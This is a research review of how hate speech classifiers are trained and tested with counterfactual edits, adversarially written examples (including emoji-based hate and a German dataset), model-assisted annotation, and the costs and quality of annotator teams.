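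A model that relies less on the quirks of its dataset should show this pattern. In the logistic regression models, gender words and slurs replaced words such as "football" among the strongest signals. But people also use gender words and the names of groups when they talk about themselves or report abuse. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested the same approach on both hateful and harmless texts that mention groups. The table shows BERT's results without and with edits in the training data.

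| Test set | Macro F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or sexist texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: tweets with identity terms | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech: HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism: posts with gender words | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism: HateCheck cases about women | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

Macro F1 rose in every test, but in three of the four the model also flagged more harmless texts. For logistic regression, the false positive rate rose in all four. Part of the gain in F1 therefore comes from models flagging more texts of both kinds. On HateCheck's cases about women, the edits raised the share of sexist texts that BERT flagged by 16 points and the share of harmless texts it flagged by 17, so it got no better at telling them apart. The edits did bring some improvement on the real posts,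 where misses fell by more than false positives rose.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common hateful posts are. About 42% of the tweets with identity terms in this test were hateful. If only 1% were hateful on a real site, then among 100,000 posts that mention a group, the model trained with edits would catch about 200 more hateful posts and wrongly flag about 6,900 more harmless ones.

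The exception is the hate speech model on HateCheck, where false positives fell to 8%. Sen and colleagues found that it had stopped flagging some warm statements about minorities as hateful. They suggest that it learned to recognise these statements because so many of the edits changed positive or negative words. HateCheck is also an unusually favourable test for this model, because its cases resemble contrast pairs. On real tweets, the model's false positives went up.

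To compare kinds of edit, the researchers then trained three versions of each model, with edits making up 20% of the data in each. One version had only edits to identity or gender words, one had only other edits (such as negation), and one had equal shares of both. On HateCheck, the version with only identity edits had the highest false positive rate for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, the version trained on the mixture flagged fewer harmless cases with no loss of F1. The order was less clear on real posts, although identity edits again produced many false positives for hate speech. On held-out texts from the sexism dataset that contained gender words, logistic regression flagged 35% of harmless texts after training on identity edits, 25% after training on the mixture and 23% after training on other edits. The figures for BERT were much closer, at 29%, 25% and 27% respectively.

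So mixing kinds of edit does seem to reduce the problem, but on real posts the evidence is thin.

### Do the edits just create new shortcuts?

Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training partly because a model might find new shortcuts in them. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked out when this happens. They studied language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If annotators always change the verb, for example from "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to compare only the verbs. It then misses a contradiction between "two children" and "three children".

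Joshi and He proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Suppose several features of a text determine its label, and annotators flip the label by editing only some of them. The unedited features are then the same under both labels, so the model learns to ignore them, along with features that really are irrelevant. If the edited features carry too little of the useful information, the model performs worse than one trained without the edited texts.

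They found the same effect in practice when they trained RoBERTa models on 1,400 examples each. A model trained on pairs in which the edit only inserted words scored 79% on new edits of that kind, while a model trained on ordinary data scored 75%. On edits involving negation, the first model scored 55% and the second 69%. Training on the full set of edits also strengthened an old shortcut of treating any sentence containing "not" as a contradiction. On examples where this shortcut fails, accuracy was 56% with the edits and 63% without them. If annotators kept adding "not" to make texts harmless, a hate speech classifier could learn a similar rule and might then miss "[group] do not belong here".

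The obvious remedy is more varied edits. Accuracy on a different dataset rose when Joshi and He added one kind of edit at a time while keeping the number of examples fixed. Simply collecting more edits didn't work as well, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data gave better results. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found that edits had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data. They argue that if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

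That seems too pessimistic for hate speech. Sen and colleagues trained their models on roughly 12,000 hate speech texts, and the edits still raised macro F1 on tweets from another dataset. Even in language inference, models learn some things from edits that they learn very inefficiently from ordinary data. Kaushik and colleagues trained a model on 8,300 examples, most of them edits, and it scored 67.1% on edited test examples, compared with 64.3% for a model trained on 500,000 ordinary examples. On the ordinary test set, the model trained mostly on edits scored 73.5%, lower than the 77.8% for a model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples.

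Varied edits can't make up for gaps in the original texts. An edited tweet about football is still about football, which helps break the link between football and sexism but gives the model no new topic. If a dataset barely mentions disabled people, small edits to it will barely mention them either. Errors in the original labels also carry over. If Samory and colleagues had not relabelled the older tweets first, they would have paid workers to remove sexism from hundreds of tweets that contained none.

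Larger edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. Its looser, machine-generated rewrites beat handwritten minimal edits in some tests of sentiment classification. But when a rewrite changes more of the text, it gives the model less precise information about which part determines the label.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

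Recent training experiments mostly use edits written by language models, often for tasks other than hate speech detection. Their results suggest that training on edits mainly helps models classify other edited texts. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), the best set of edits raised accuracy on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but on the ordinary test set only from 87.2% to 88.4%. The quality of the edits also matters. *Macro* (2026) compared several sources of edits for topic classification, and one of them lowered accuracy on both datasets. *Labels or Input?* (2025) reports that adding harmless counterparts of hateful memes made classifiers more robust.

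Some researchers also use "counterfactual" for edits that swap the social group a text mentions but keep the label. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, makes these swaps using a list of Dutch terms for social groups. The edited texts can reveal whether a model treats the same statement differently depending on which group it is about.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran this test on four current language models, using 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups. The models followed written instructions and had no extra training on pairs. All four averaged at least 95% accuracy across hateful and harmless cases. At that level, testing on opposite-label pairs added little, because a model's accuracy on the separate texts almost exactly predicted its accuracy on whole pairs.

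When the target group was swapped, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often described hostility towards women as personal dislike. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. On harmless sentences, most differences between groups disappeared once the wording was identical, and many of the remaining errors involved reclaimed slurs. MiniMax M3.1 Flash still had an older weakness, labelling as hateful 27 of 173 texts that quote hate to challenge it, with similar error rates for every group.

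## Can annotators be aimed at a known weakness and helped to vary their examples?

Vidgen and colleagues gave their annotators 22 categories of difficult text to write about. In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) concentrated on a single weakness, hate expressed with emoji. They wrote a test suite to measure how badly classifiers handled it, then had trained annotators write examples to fix the problem. People who write against a model for weeks tend to run out of ideas, so two years later Goldzycher and colleagues gave their German annotators a new kind of help in each round after the first.

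### Why emoji confuse classifiers

An emoji can replace a word, such as the name of a group or a threatening verb, or change the meaning of the words around it. For example, adding a disgusted face to the end of the neutral statement "My new manager is [group]" makes it hateful.

Older classifiers had little chance of learning this. By default, BERT converts emoji into a symbol that means "unknown", so it can't tell a heart from a knife. The training data also contained few examples. Kirk and colleagues' figures imply that the Davidson dataset, which trained one of the two BERT models tested on HateCheck, has about 100 hateful tweets with emoji, and that the Founta dataset, which trained the other model, has a little over 700.

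A list of banned emoji wouldn't solve the problem. *The Hidden Language of Harm* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to label the role of each emoji in 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019. Few of the emoji were offensive in themselves; most intensified the offence, softened it or had nothing to do with it. The most common emoji in those three roles overlapped heavily. The study covers offensive language in general and relies on a model's labels, so its proportions are rough, but it suggests that a classifier has to process the emoji and the words together.

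### A test suite for one weakness

To find out how people use emoji to express hate, Kirk and colleagues read earlier research and searched Twitter for two weeks in April 2021, using combinations of potentially hateful emoji and words. They sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets into types and developed seven tests, called HatemojiCheck. In four, an emoji replaces a threatening verb, the name of a group, an insulting description, or two of these at once. The other three add a negative emoji to a neutral statement, add a friendly emoji to a hateful one, or replace letters within a word with emoji.

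The lead author wrote templates and filled them with the names of six groups, much as the HateCheck team had done, which gave 2,126 hateful cases. Another 1,804 cases are small edits of these that swap the group for an unprotected target such as accountants or pizza, reverse the sentiment, remove the emoji, or put it into words. Removing the emoji or putting it into words usually keeps the meaning, so these edits show how much of a classifier's difficulty comes from the emoji itself. Three annotators labelled all 3,930 cases. The researchers reviewed 289 that someone had disputed or found unrealistic, and replaced 119 of them.

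The table shows the percentage of cases that classifiers labelled correctly. The "starting model" is a DeBERTa model (a later relative of BERT) trained on Vidgen and colleagues' starting data and the data from all four of their rounds. The last column gives the range for the three models that Kirk and colleagues then trained.

| Cases | Perspective | Starting model | After training on emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
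| *Hateful texts* | | | |
| Emoji replaces the group's name | 14 | 33 | 83 |
| Emoji replace two parts of the sentence | 0 | 3 | 70–79 |
| Negative emoji follows a neutral statement | 73 | 69 | 87–99 |
| *Harmless texts* | | | |
| Supportive emoji replaces the threatening verb | 20 | 42 | 73–77 |
| *All 3,930 cases* | 69 | 78 | 87–88 |

Perspective recognised 14% of hateful statements in which an emoji replaced the target group's name, but 98% of the same statements with the name written out. Its overall accuracy was barely better than the 68% it would have achieved by labelling every case hateful. The starting model had similar weaknesses, even though it labelled 96% of HateCheck correctly. Four rounds of adversarial collection had not prepared it for hate expressed with emoji, which the annotators had rarely written.

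### Three rounds in three weeks

Ten trained annotators wrote the new training data on Dynabench in May and June 2021, one round a week. None of them had checked the test suite. Every entry had to be realistic, be clearly hateful or clearly harmless, and contain at least one emoji. Two other annotators checked each entry, and an expert resolved disagreements.

The annotators then turned each entry into a contrast pair. They could change the emoji and keep the words, or keep the emoji and change as few words as possible. Using both kinds of edit discourages the model from ignoring emoji or treating them as signs of hate in themselves. The finished dataset has 5,912 entries; half are hateful, and half are edited versions of other entries.

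After each round, the team trained eight candidates for the next target model, combining two architectures with four amounts of repetition for the new texts. It chose the candidate with the highest average of two accuracy scores, one on the new round and one on all the earlier rounds. This guarded against choosing a model that had improved on emoji but become worse at recognising hate without them. The team used its test sets to make this choice, so the scores below may be slightly too high.

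| Target model | Emoji entries, F1 | Text-only entries, F1 | HatemojiCheck, accuracy | HateCheck, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 0.49 | 0.85 | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| After the first | 0.77 | 0.84 | 87.9% | 96.1% |
| After the second | 0.76 | 0.84 | 86.7% | 95.5% |
| After the third | 0.76 | 0.84 | 87.1% | 96.6% |

(F1 here is the score for the hateful class alone, not macro F1.)

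One week's work, about 2,000 entries, raised F1 on the emoji test sets from 0.49 to 0.77 and lowered it by only about a point on text-only entries. The emoji gain is somewhat exaggerated, because a third of the emoji test entries come from the first week, when the annotators were trying to fool the model that scored 0.49. On HatemojiCheck, a test suite that was not written to fool any of these models, the gain was 10 percentage points. That is a large improvement for so little writing. However, the same researchers designed the suite and trained the annotators, and they presumably had the same kinds of emoji use in mind for both.

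The first two models retrained on the new data were still right only 45% and 43% of the time on plain statements with no emoji, such as "My new manager is [group]". They labelled about 96% of HateCheck correctly, even though it includes tests on neutral mentions of groups, so this failure was hard to see from their HateCheck scores.

The improvement was also uneven. The final model was more accurate than the starting model for each of the six groups, but its error rates varied more between groups. A measure of how equal the error rates are, which is 1 when they are the same for every group, fell from 0.77 to 0.60.

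### Why did the gains stop after one round?

The second and third weeks of writing added almost nothing to any of these scores. The model's error rate on the annotators' original entries also levelled off. It was over 60% in the first emoji round, fell by 24 points in the second and by one more in the third.

One explanation is that the easily fixed errors came first. In the first week, annotators fooled the model by substituting emoji for groups' names or for letters in slurs. By the third week these tricks no longer worked well, and the annotators had moved on to irony, satire and mockery. Entries that were only implicitly hateful rose from 7% to 28% of all hateful entries. HatemojiCheck consists of short, simple statements, so learning something about irony would do little to raise a model's score on it. But the emoji test sets include entries from the third week, and scores on those sets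 didn't rise either.

The way the team mixed the data may also have mattered. It repeated the first week's texts 100 times, the second week's once and the third week's five times. As a result, the second week's 1,572 training texts made up only about 0.1% of the data for the next model, and the third week's only about 0.5% for the last one. The team tried heavier repetition but chose these amounts because they scored best. Half of that score depended on the older rounds, which would count against a model that specialised in the new texts.

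Small differences between the later models mean little. The emoji test sets have only 593 entries, which gives each model's accuracy a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the team trained each model only once.

Vidgen and colleagues' final round of examples also failed to improve scores on the same kind of text, so the problem is not limited to emoji. For a team fixing a narrow weakness, the evidence favours writing one or two thousand examples, retraining and testing again before paying for more. By 2023, general-purpose chatbots had matched much of this progress. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports a macro F1 of 82.6 out of 100 on tests of emoji-based hate.

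### Four rounds with different kinds of help

Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators can run out of ideas and begin to write unrealistic, simplistic or easily classified texts. Goldzycher and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing what they showed annotators while building the German Adversarial Hate speech Dataset (GAHD) from July to November 2023.

The first target model was a German language model with about 335 million parameters, trained on 5,158 labelled tweets and newspaper comments. The English project had started with about 90 times as many texts. Because the German dataset was so much smaller, new examples could make up a large share of the training data without being repeated.

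In round 1 the annotators had no help. They wrote 2,175 different texts and fooled the model with 41% of their entries. Their disagreements exposed gaps in the guidelines. For instance, some texts quoted hate without indicating whether the writer agreed with it, so the team asked annotators to include a subtle hint of the writer's attitude from then on.

For round 2, the team ran Vidgen and colleagues' English texts through Google Translate and gave the German versions to the retrained model. A text became a candidate if the model's label differed from the original English one. Annotators checked each candidate for translation errors and for whether it made sense in a German-speaking country. This produced 3,996 examples, about three-quarters of them hateful. The team also hoped that reading these texts would inspire annotators to write new ones, but they added only 138.

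Round 3 relied on the assumption that published news rarely contains hate speech, so almost any news sentence the model flags is a false positive. The team ran the model on one million sentences from German news articles of 2022, and it flagged 8,056. Annotators checked 3,227 of the flagged sentences, starting with those the model was most confident about. They marked only 87 as hateful, and an expert disagreed about 40 of those. The expert did not review the sentences marked harmless, so any hateful sentence the annotators missed stayed in the dataset with the wrong label.

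In round 4 the annotators wrote contrast pairs. The team picked out earlier texts that the current model classified incorrectly or with low confidence, and gave each annotator about 300 of them to edit. This saved them from searching for weaknesses and focused the new examples where the model was least reliable. The annotators produced 1,253 edits and wrote 160 texts of their own.

| Round | What annotators worked from | Texts | Hateful | Share that fooled the model |
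|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 2,175 | 46% | 41% |
| 2 | Translated English texts | 4,134 | 74% | Nearly all translations, 35% of new texts |
| 3 | News sentences flagged as hateful | 3,227 | 1.5% | Nearly all |
| 4 | Earlier texts that the model found hard | 1,460 | 39% | 38% of edits, 31% of new texts |

About two-thirds of GAHD's 10,996 texts are therefore translations or news sentences that the annotators checked but did not write. The news sentences came from published newspapers, so they aren't synthetic data. The team selected the texts in rounds 2 and 3 because they had fooled the model, so the near-perfect fooling rates in those rounds don't measure the annotators' skill.

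The topics look varied. Goldzycher and colleagues grouped the texts automatically by similarity and found 22 clusters, on subjects including the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and football, as well as particular groups. But the number of clusters depends heavily on the settings. In an earlier analysis of the dataset, *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection* (Schneider and Goldzycher, 2024) found eight clusters and left more than 7,000 texts unassigned.

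### Large gains on HateCheck, a small loss on web posts

To measure the effect, the team trained the model on the original web texts, then added GAHD's rounds one at a time, averaging results over ten training runs. Adding all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on both GAHD's test set and the German version of HateCheck. On GAHD's test set, it rose from 0.62 to 0.82. Only GPT-4 scored higher among the language models and moderation services the team tried. Earlier rounds contributed more than later ones, as in the English projects.

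Many texts in GAHD's own test set were included only because an earlier version of the model had mislabelled them, so part of the gain on that set comes from how it was built. German HateCheck is better evidence, because a native-speaking specialist wrote its cases for *Multilingual HateCheck*, and at least 12 crowdworkers helped to check them, before the GAHD project began. It is not fully independent of GAHD, though, because Paul Röttger worked on both HateCheck and GAHD, and the translated texts in round 2 come from the English project whose categories closely match many of HateCheck's tests.

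On held-out web texts from the original datasets, macro F1 fell slightly after the team added round 2. Schneider and Goldzycher do not find this surprising, because those texts have the same sampling biases as the web training data, and adversarial examples are meant to counteract those biases. That is plausible, but the score would also drop if the model had become worse at classifying ordinary posts, and results on these test sets can't show which explanation is right. Schneider and Goldzycher accept that neither kind of test set represents the texts a classifier is used on in practice.

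### Equal numbers of examples from each round

The rounds differ in size and came in a fixed order, so it is hard to judge each round's contribution from the running totals. Goldzycher and colleagues therefore drew 800 training texts at random from each round, added them to the web texts and trained a new model each time. They did the same with 800 texts drawn from all four rounds together, and repeated every version ten times with new samples.

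The model trained only on web texts labelled 76.8% of German HateCheck cases correctly. Adding texts from round 1 alone raised accuracy by 2.8 points, round 2 by 1.2 and round 4 by 1.3, while round 3 lowered it by 2.1. Adding the mixture of rounds raised it by 9.8 points. Adding all 7,701 of GAHD's training texts raised it by 12.2, so the mixture achieved 80% of the full gain with about a tenth of the texts. Mixing rounds also worked better in an earlier version of the experiment, which used 1,000 texts per round and five repetitions.

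HateCheck's separate tests help explain why. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on some of these tests after the team added 800 texts from each source.

| Test | Web texts only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of source that is hateful* | 33% | 46% | 74% | 1.5% | 39% | 42% |
| *Hateful texts* | | | | | | |
| Implicit derogation | 74.5% | −3 | +23 | −31 | −30 | +3 |
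| Direct threats | 93.6% | −8 | +6 | −27 | −38 | −7 |
| Negated positive statements | 82.9% | −6 | +17 | −19 | −35 | +3 |
| *Harmless texts* | | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 35.7% | +46 | −31 | +45 | +58 | +55 |
| Negated hate | 24.3% | +31 | −23 | +39 | +55 | +55 |
| Condemning hate while quoting it | 29.0% | +14 | +3 | +26 | +37 | +53 |

Round 2, which is mostly hateful, made the model better at detecting hate and generally worse at classifying harmless texts correctly. Round 3, which is almost entirely harmless, had the opposite effect. After round 3, accuracy rose by 39 points on negated hate and fell by 27 points on direct threats. The round's news sentences are very unlikely to have taught the model how people negate hateful claims, but both changes would be expected if the model had become more reluctant to flag anything. Goldzycher and colleagues likewise attribute round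 2's effects to its high proportion of hate speech.

The proportion of hate can't be the whole explanation. Round 4, at 39% hateful, slightly raised the overall share of hate in the training data, but the model still flagged far fewer texts of every kind in the table. A likely reason is that, for most contrast pairs, the sample contained the edited text but not the original, which belongs to an earlier round. Nearly two-thirds of the edits are harmless, so training on round 4 alone would give the model many harmless texts that resemble hate without their hateful originals. The model might then learn that such texts are usually harmless. The team did not test this.

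Unlike either extreme, the mixture raised accuracy on the three harmless tests in the table by more than 50 points while changing accuracy on the hateful ones by at most 7 points. The model must have become better at telling hateful texts from harmless ones, because a shift in how readily it flags texts can't produce that pattern. Accuracy fell on some other tests. The largest drop was 26 points, on hate phrased as a question, and it shrank to 7 points with the full dataset.

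Some of the mixture's advantage may come from a better balance of labels rather than from variety. Using samples with the same share of hateful texts for every round would have separated the two effects, but round 3 has only 48 hateful sentences. Variety probably matters as well, because round 1's share of hateful texts was close to the mixture's, yet it raised accuracy by only 2.8 points.

Schneider and Goldzycher conclude that a text helps more if an annotator writes it than if an annotator only checks it, but that checking is faster, which may make up the difference. The mixture supports using both, since about two-thirds of it came from rounds 2 and 3, which had helped little by themselves. However, the experiment covered only three kinds of help in one language, and used only the model that the annotators had been trying to fool.

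### Help in other languages

GAHD has since been used as a German benchmark in other work, including *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which compares ways of instructing language models. Projects in other languages have also asked people to supply new texts and given them different kinds of guidance.

*APEACH* (2022) used paid crowdworkers to write a Korean test set instead of collecting posts from the web. It reports that this produced a variety of topics and reduced the privacy and licensing problems that come with real posts. It also found that workers' intuitions about hate speech differed a great deal between groups.

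*A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (2024) describes a project in Afrikaans, Ukrainian and other languages that recruited international students who knew what hate speech looked like in the countries concerned. Before starting, the students learned the categories from pairs of sentences that differed only in polarity or in the presence of profanity. They could then decide for themselves what counted as profane in their own culture. A second native speaker labelled part of the data, and the briefing evidently did not work equally well for every subject. Agreement beyond chance on two broad classes was 0.82 for Afrikaans texts about Black people but only 0.58 for Afrikaans texts about LGBTQ people, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

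### Suggestions from a language model

Goldzycher and colleagues propose that language models could give annotators more ideas. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues had already tested this in *Models in the Loop* (2021) for question answering, a task with no hateful content. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote questions about it and marked the answers in the text. In the adversarial settings, they earned a bonus for each valid question that the target model got wrong. In most settings, they could also ask a second model to suggest a question, which they could accept, edit or ignore. In some versions, it suggested the answer too.

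The researchers compared 20 settings and collected 2,000 checked questions in each. They trained a new model on each set and measured its F1 score, out of 100, on questions that other people had written to fool a RoBERTa model and on out-of-domain datasets. Five of the settings appear below.

| Setting | Median time per question | Fooled the model | Time per successful question | F1, adversarial questions | F1, out-of-domain |
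|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard collection | 57 s | 0.6% | 192 min | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial, no suggestions | 62 s | 1.9% | 81 min | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, hard questions suggested | 64 s | 6.3% | 21 min | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Adversarial, likely questions and answers suggested | 39 s | 5.6% | 16 min | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, hard questions and answers suggested | 44 s | 9.5% | 11 min | 30.3 | 55.2 |

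("Hard" suggestions are those that the target model answered worst, and "likely" ones are those to which the suggesting model gave the highest probability. The suggesting model in these three settings had learned from earlier adversarial questions.)

Suggestions made the workers much more productive. In the last setting, workers with suggestions fooled the model about five times as often as those without and spent less time on each question. Much of the time saved came from suggesting answers as well as questions, which made the job more like checking. Suggested questions alone often saved no time, and the harder ones tended to slow workers down.

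The effect on training was less impressive. The best assisted settings beat unassisted adversarial collection on questions written to fool a model, but all 15 assisted adversarial settings scored lower than it did on the out-of-domain datasets, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. Bartolo and colleagues describe the results outside the hardest test sets as comparable, but the losses were consistent, and the settings with the highest fooling rates were among the weaker ones on out-of-domain questions. A model that learned to write questions from earlier datasets may steer people towards the kinds of question those datasets already contain. If the same happened with hate speech, annotators could fool the target model more often, yet a classifier trained on their examples could do worse on texts from other sources.

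## What does it cost in money, variety and strain, compared with crowdsourcing?

The English, emoji and German projects all hired small teams of trained annotators. Crowdworkers usually cost less, and there are far more of them. But a project can't easily teach a detailed definition of hate speech to anonymous people who stay for a few tasks, or notice when the work upsets them.

### Wages and hours

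Vidgen and colleagues paid their 20 annotators £16 an hour, nearly 50% more than the local living wage of £10.85. Ten people worked for 12 weeks and another ten joined for the last four. Each was paid to attend an introductory session, half a day of training, at least one individual session and a short meeting every working day. Kirk and colleagues paid ten annotators the same rate for three weeks, and paid an expert £20 an hour to check quality. Goldzycher and colleagues hired seven people for 30 hours each at more than 30 Swiss francs an hour, then used the rest of the budget to hire two more for the final round.

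None of the three projects published a cost per text, so the table gives rough estimates. The two British projects did not publish their total hours either, and Schneider and Goldzycher's final report on the German project, which had Swiss government funding, contains no budget. For the British projects, the low estimate assumes 15 hours a week per person, which matches a commonly recommended limit of three hours a day for work with hateful content, and the high estimate assumes 35. The estimate for the German project assumes that the two late recruits also worked 30 hours each.

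| Project | Assumed hours | Annotators' wages | Texts | Wages per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,400–5,600 | £38,400–£89,600 | 41,255 | £0.93–£2.17 |
| Emoji | 450–1,050 | £7,200–£16,800 | 5,912 | £1.22–£2.84 |
| German | 270 | at least CHF 8,100 | 10,996 | at least CHF 0.74 |

The German figure is low partly because annotators only had to check about two-thirds of the texts, which were translations or news sentences.

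Annotators' wages are only part of the cost. Experts reviewed 3,719 entries in the English project, about 9% of the total, and 208 of the 2,175 texts in the first German round. In the German project the experts were the paper's own authors, so their time isn't counted as a wage. Vidgen and colleagues write that they also needed a website, a server that returned the model's label quickly, and a team that combined social science, linguistics and machine learning. Training one of their models took up to about a day on eight graphics processors, while training and testing a German target model took about 40 minutes on one.

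The closest crowdsourced price comparison is the study of edited sexist texts by Samory and colleagues, who paid 20 cents per edit. At that rate, their roughly 2,200 edits cost about $440, before the marketplace's fees and the cost of checking. Even the lowest estimate for the English project is several times higher per text, though the jobs were very different. Samory's workers removed the sexism from sentences they were given, whereas the trained annotators invented texts, or searched for real hate and reworked it, and then checked one another's entries.

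Trained people can be inexpensive to hire by the hour. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a project that labels attitudes towards people and topics in online media, recruited four temporary workers at $15 an hour with help from a staffing agency. Each worked about 20 hours a week for eight weeks, for a total of roughly $9,600 in wages. Wider comparisons are difficult because many projects don't mention pay. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only five works that reported paying their annotators.

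### The price of fooling the model

Some of the entries that a project pays for don't fool the target model. If an entry costs c and a share p of entries fool the model, then:

cost per fooling entry = c / p

If each entry costs £2, getting one that fools the model costs an average of £3.66 (2 / 0.547) at the first English round's error rate of 54.7%. At the fourth round's rate of 27.7%, it costs £7.22 (2 / 0.277), nearly twice as much. In the German project, the share of freely written texts that fooled the model fell from 41.3% in the first round to 31.3% in the last, which raises the cost of each successful text by about a third.

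The effort needed to fool the model also depends on the kind of hate. Over the last three English rounds, 18.2% of threatening entries fooled it, so annotators had to write between five and six for each success. Entries that supported hateful people or organisations fooled it most often, at 55.4%, or fewer than two entries per success. But annotators wrote fewer of these than of any other kind, about 1% of the hateful entries.

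The formula assumes that every entry costs the same, which isn't quite true. From the second English round onwards, colleagues apparently checked original entries only if they had fooled the model. If writing an entry costs w and checking a successful one costs v, each success costs w / p + v. With both at £1, the fall in the error rate raises this cost by 63%, from £2.83 to £4.61. But writing probably became more expensive in the later rounds, when annotators searched forums for material and their texts grew longer.

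The price of a fooling entry, c / p, rises partly because a better model makes fewer mistakes to find. Teams care about how much the classifier improves for the money, and that can get worse much faster than c / p does. After the first week of the emoji project, the price of a fooling entry rose by more than half, while the next two weeks of writing brought almost no improvement in the classifier.

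Entries that fail to fool the model can still be useful. A model may label a hateful text correctly with a score of only 0.55, and training on it will push the score higher. Goldzycher and colleagues built part of their fourth round on such texts. Correctly classified texts can also stop a model from overcorrecting. A classifier that trains only on harmless texts it wrongly flagged may learn to flag less of everything, much as the German model did after training on news sentences. A text that one model gets right may also fool the next model or one with a different design. If every entry goes into training, as in the English project, c is arguably a fairer measure of price than c / p.

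### Do trained annotators produce better labels?

Trained annotators often agree with one another, at least on texts they wrote to be clear. In the German project, Cohen's kappa between the writer and the checker was 0.83 in the first round and 0.89 on the contrast pairs. The English team's Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read in the same way, fell from 0.815 to 0.52 as the texts became more realistic. For comparison, Vidgen and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.45 for a well-known dataset in which crowdworkers labelled personal attacks in Wikipedia comments.

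The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of training annotators. The Wikipedia comments came from real arguments, while the German annotators had instructions to avoid borderline cases, which raises agreement whoever does the labelling. On the English texts closest to real posts, the trained team did only slightly better than the crowd. None of these projects gave both groups the same texts and guidelines, as a fair test would require.

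Trained annotators can still misunderstand the definition of hate speech. An expert rejected 40 of the 87 news sentences that German annotators had marked as hateful, and all 40 had been marked by the same person. Most of them either expressed hostility towards groups outside the project's definition or quoted hate without endorsing it. In a team of seven, one person's misreading can affect a large share of the data, but it is easier to trace and correct than an error by someone who labelled 20 texts and left.

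Wang and colleagues found that 29 of the 135 datasets in their survey relied on crowdsourcing. They argue that crowds suit projects meant to record how opinions differ, while small, hand-picked teams suit projects in which everyone should apply one definition, because meetings and training can help annotators apply it consistently. Researchers can screen crowdworkers by their past approval rates, or hide test questions among the real ones. But about half of the 135 datasets came with no clear account of any quality control.

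Adversarial collection needs one definition of hate speech, applied consistently, because a writer's labelling mistake can look like a successful attack. The risk is greater if workers earn a bonus for each success, since they are then paid for any mistake that nobody catches. Crowdworkers can still do the work. Dinan and colleagues used them to collect offensive language adversarially in 2019, and others have since done the same for other language tasks. Crowdworkers can also be reliable when the job is narrow and someone checks the result. In Samory's study, which had them edit sexist messages to remove the sexism, annotators considered only 2.3% of the edited messages still sexist. A project could have crowdworkers write the examples and a trained team check them, which would use the team's more expensive time where consistency matters most.

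### A small team writes like itself

A classifier can learn the habits of the people who wrote its training data. If one annotator tends to start hateful texts with "honestly", the model may treat the word as a sign of hate. Tests won't reveal this if the same annotator wrote some of the test texts.

Vidgen and colleagues ran into this problem in the second round. The model scored well when every annotator's texts appeared in both the training and test data, but substantially worse when the researchers kept some annotators' texts out of training. From then on, about half of each round's test set came from one to four annotators whose texts were not in the training data. The development sets contained only texts by annotators who were also represented in the training data.

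Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the improvement depended on testing the model on writers whose work was in its training data. The table shows the rise in macro F1, in points out of 100, from the first target model, which was trained on none of the team's writing, to a model trained on all four rounds.

| Texts from | Gain, familiar annotators only | Gain, half from new annotators |
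|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 51 | 45 |
| Round 2 | 25 | 24 |
| Round 3 | 19 | 11 |
| Round 4 | 20 | 12 |

The gain was smaller on the mixed sets in every round, by about 40% in the last two. Familiarity may not explain all of this, because the mixed sets for rounds 3 and 4 were also easier for the first model, which left less room for improvement. The models still clearly improved on texts by people whose writing they had not trained on, though by less than the development scores suggest.

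Annotators made the problem worse by using templates, which are sentences reused with only the group changed. They told the researchers they did this partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate. Once an annotator finds a sentence that fools the model, 20 copies may count as 20 successes and take very little time to write. The cost per fooling entry then looks low, even though the project has found only one weakness.

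Many copies of a sentence are also easy to learn, since the model only has to recognise the pattern. If some copies end up in the test data, the model's score rises without any broader improvement, so the team banned templates. HateCheck uses templates only for testing, where identical wording lets researchers compare errors across groups.

With a larger team, each person's habits would affect the data less, and the team would take longer to run out of ideas. But Kirk and colleagues point out that annotators need training, supervision and support, which limits how many people a project can take on. Goldzycher and colleagues used as many annotators as their budget and administration allowed, and had only nine.

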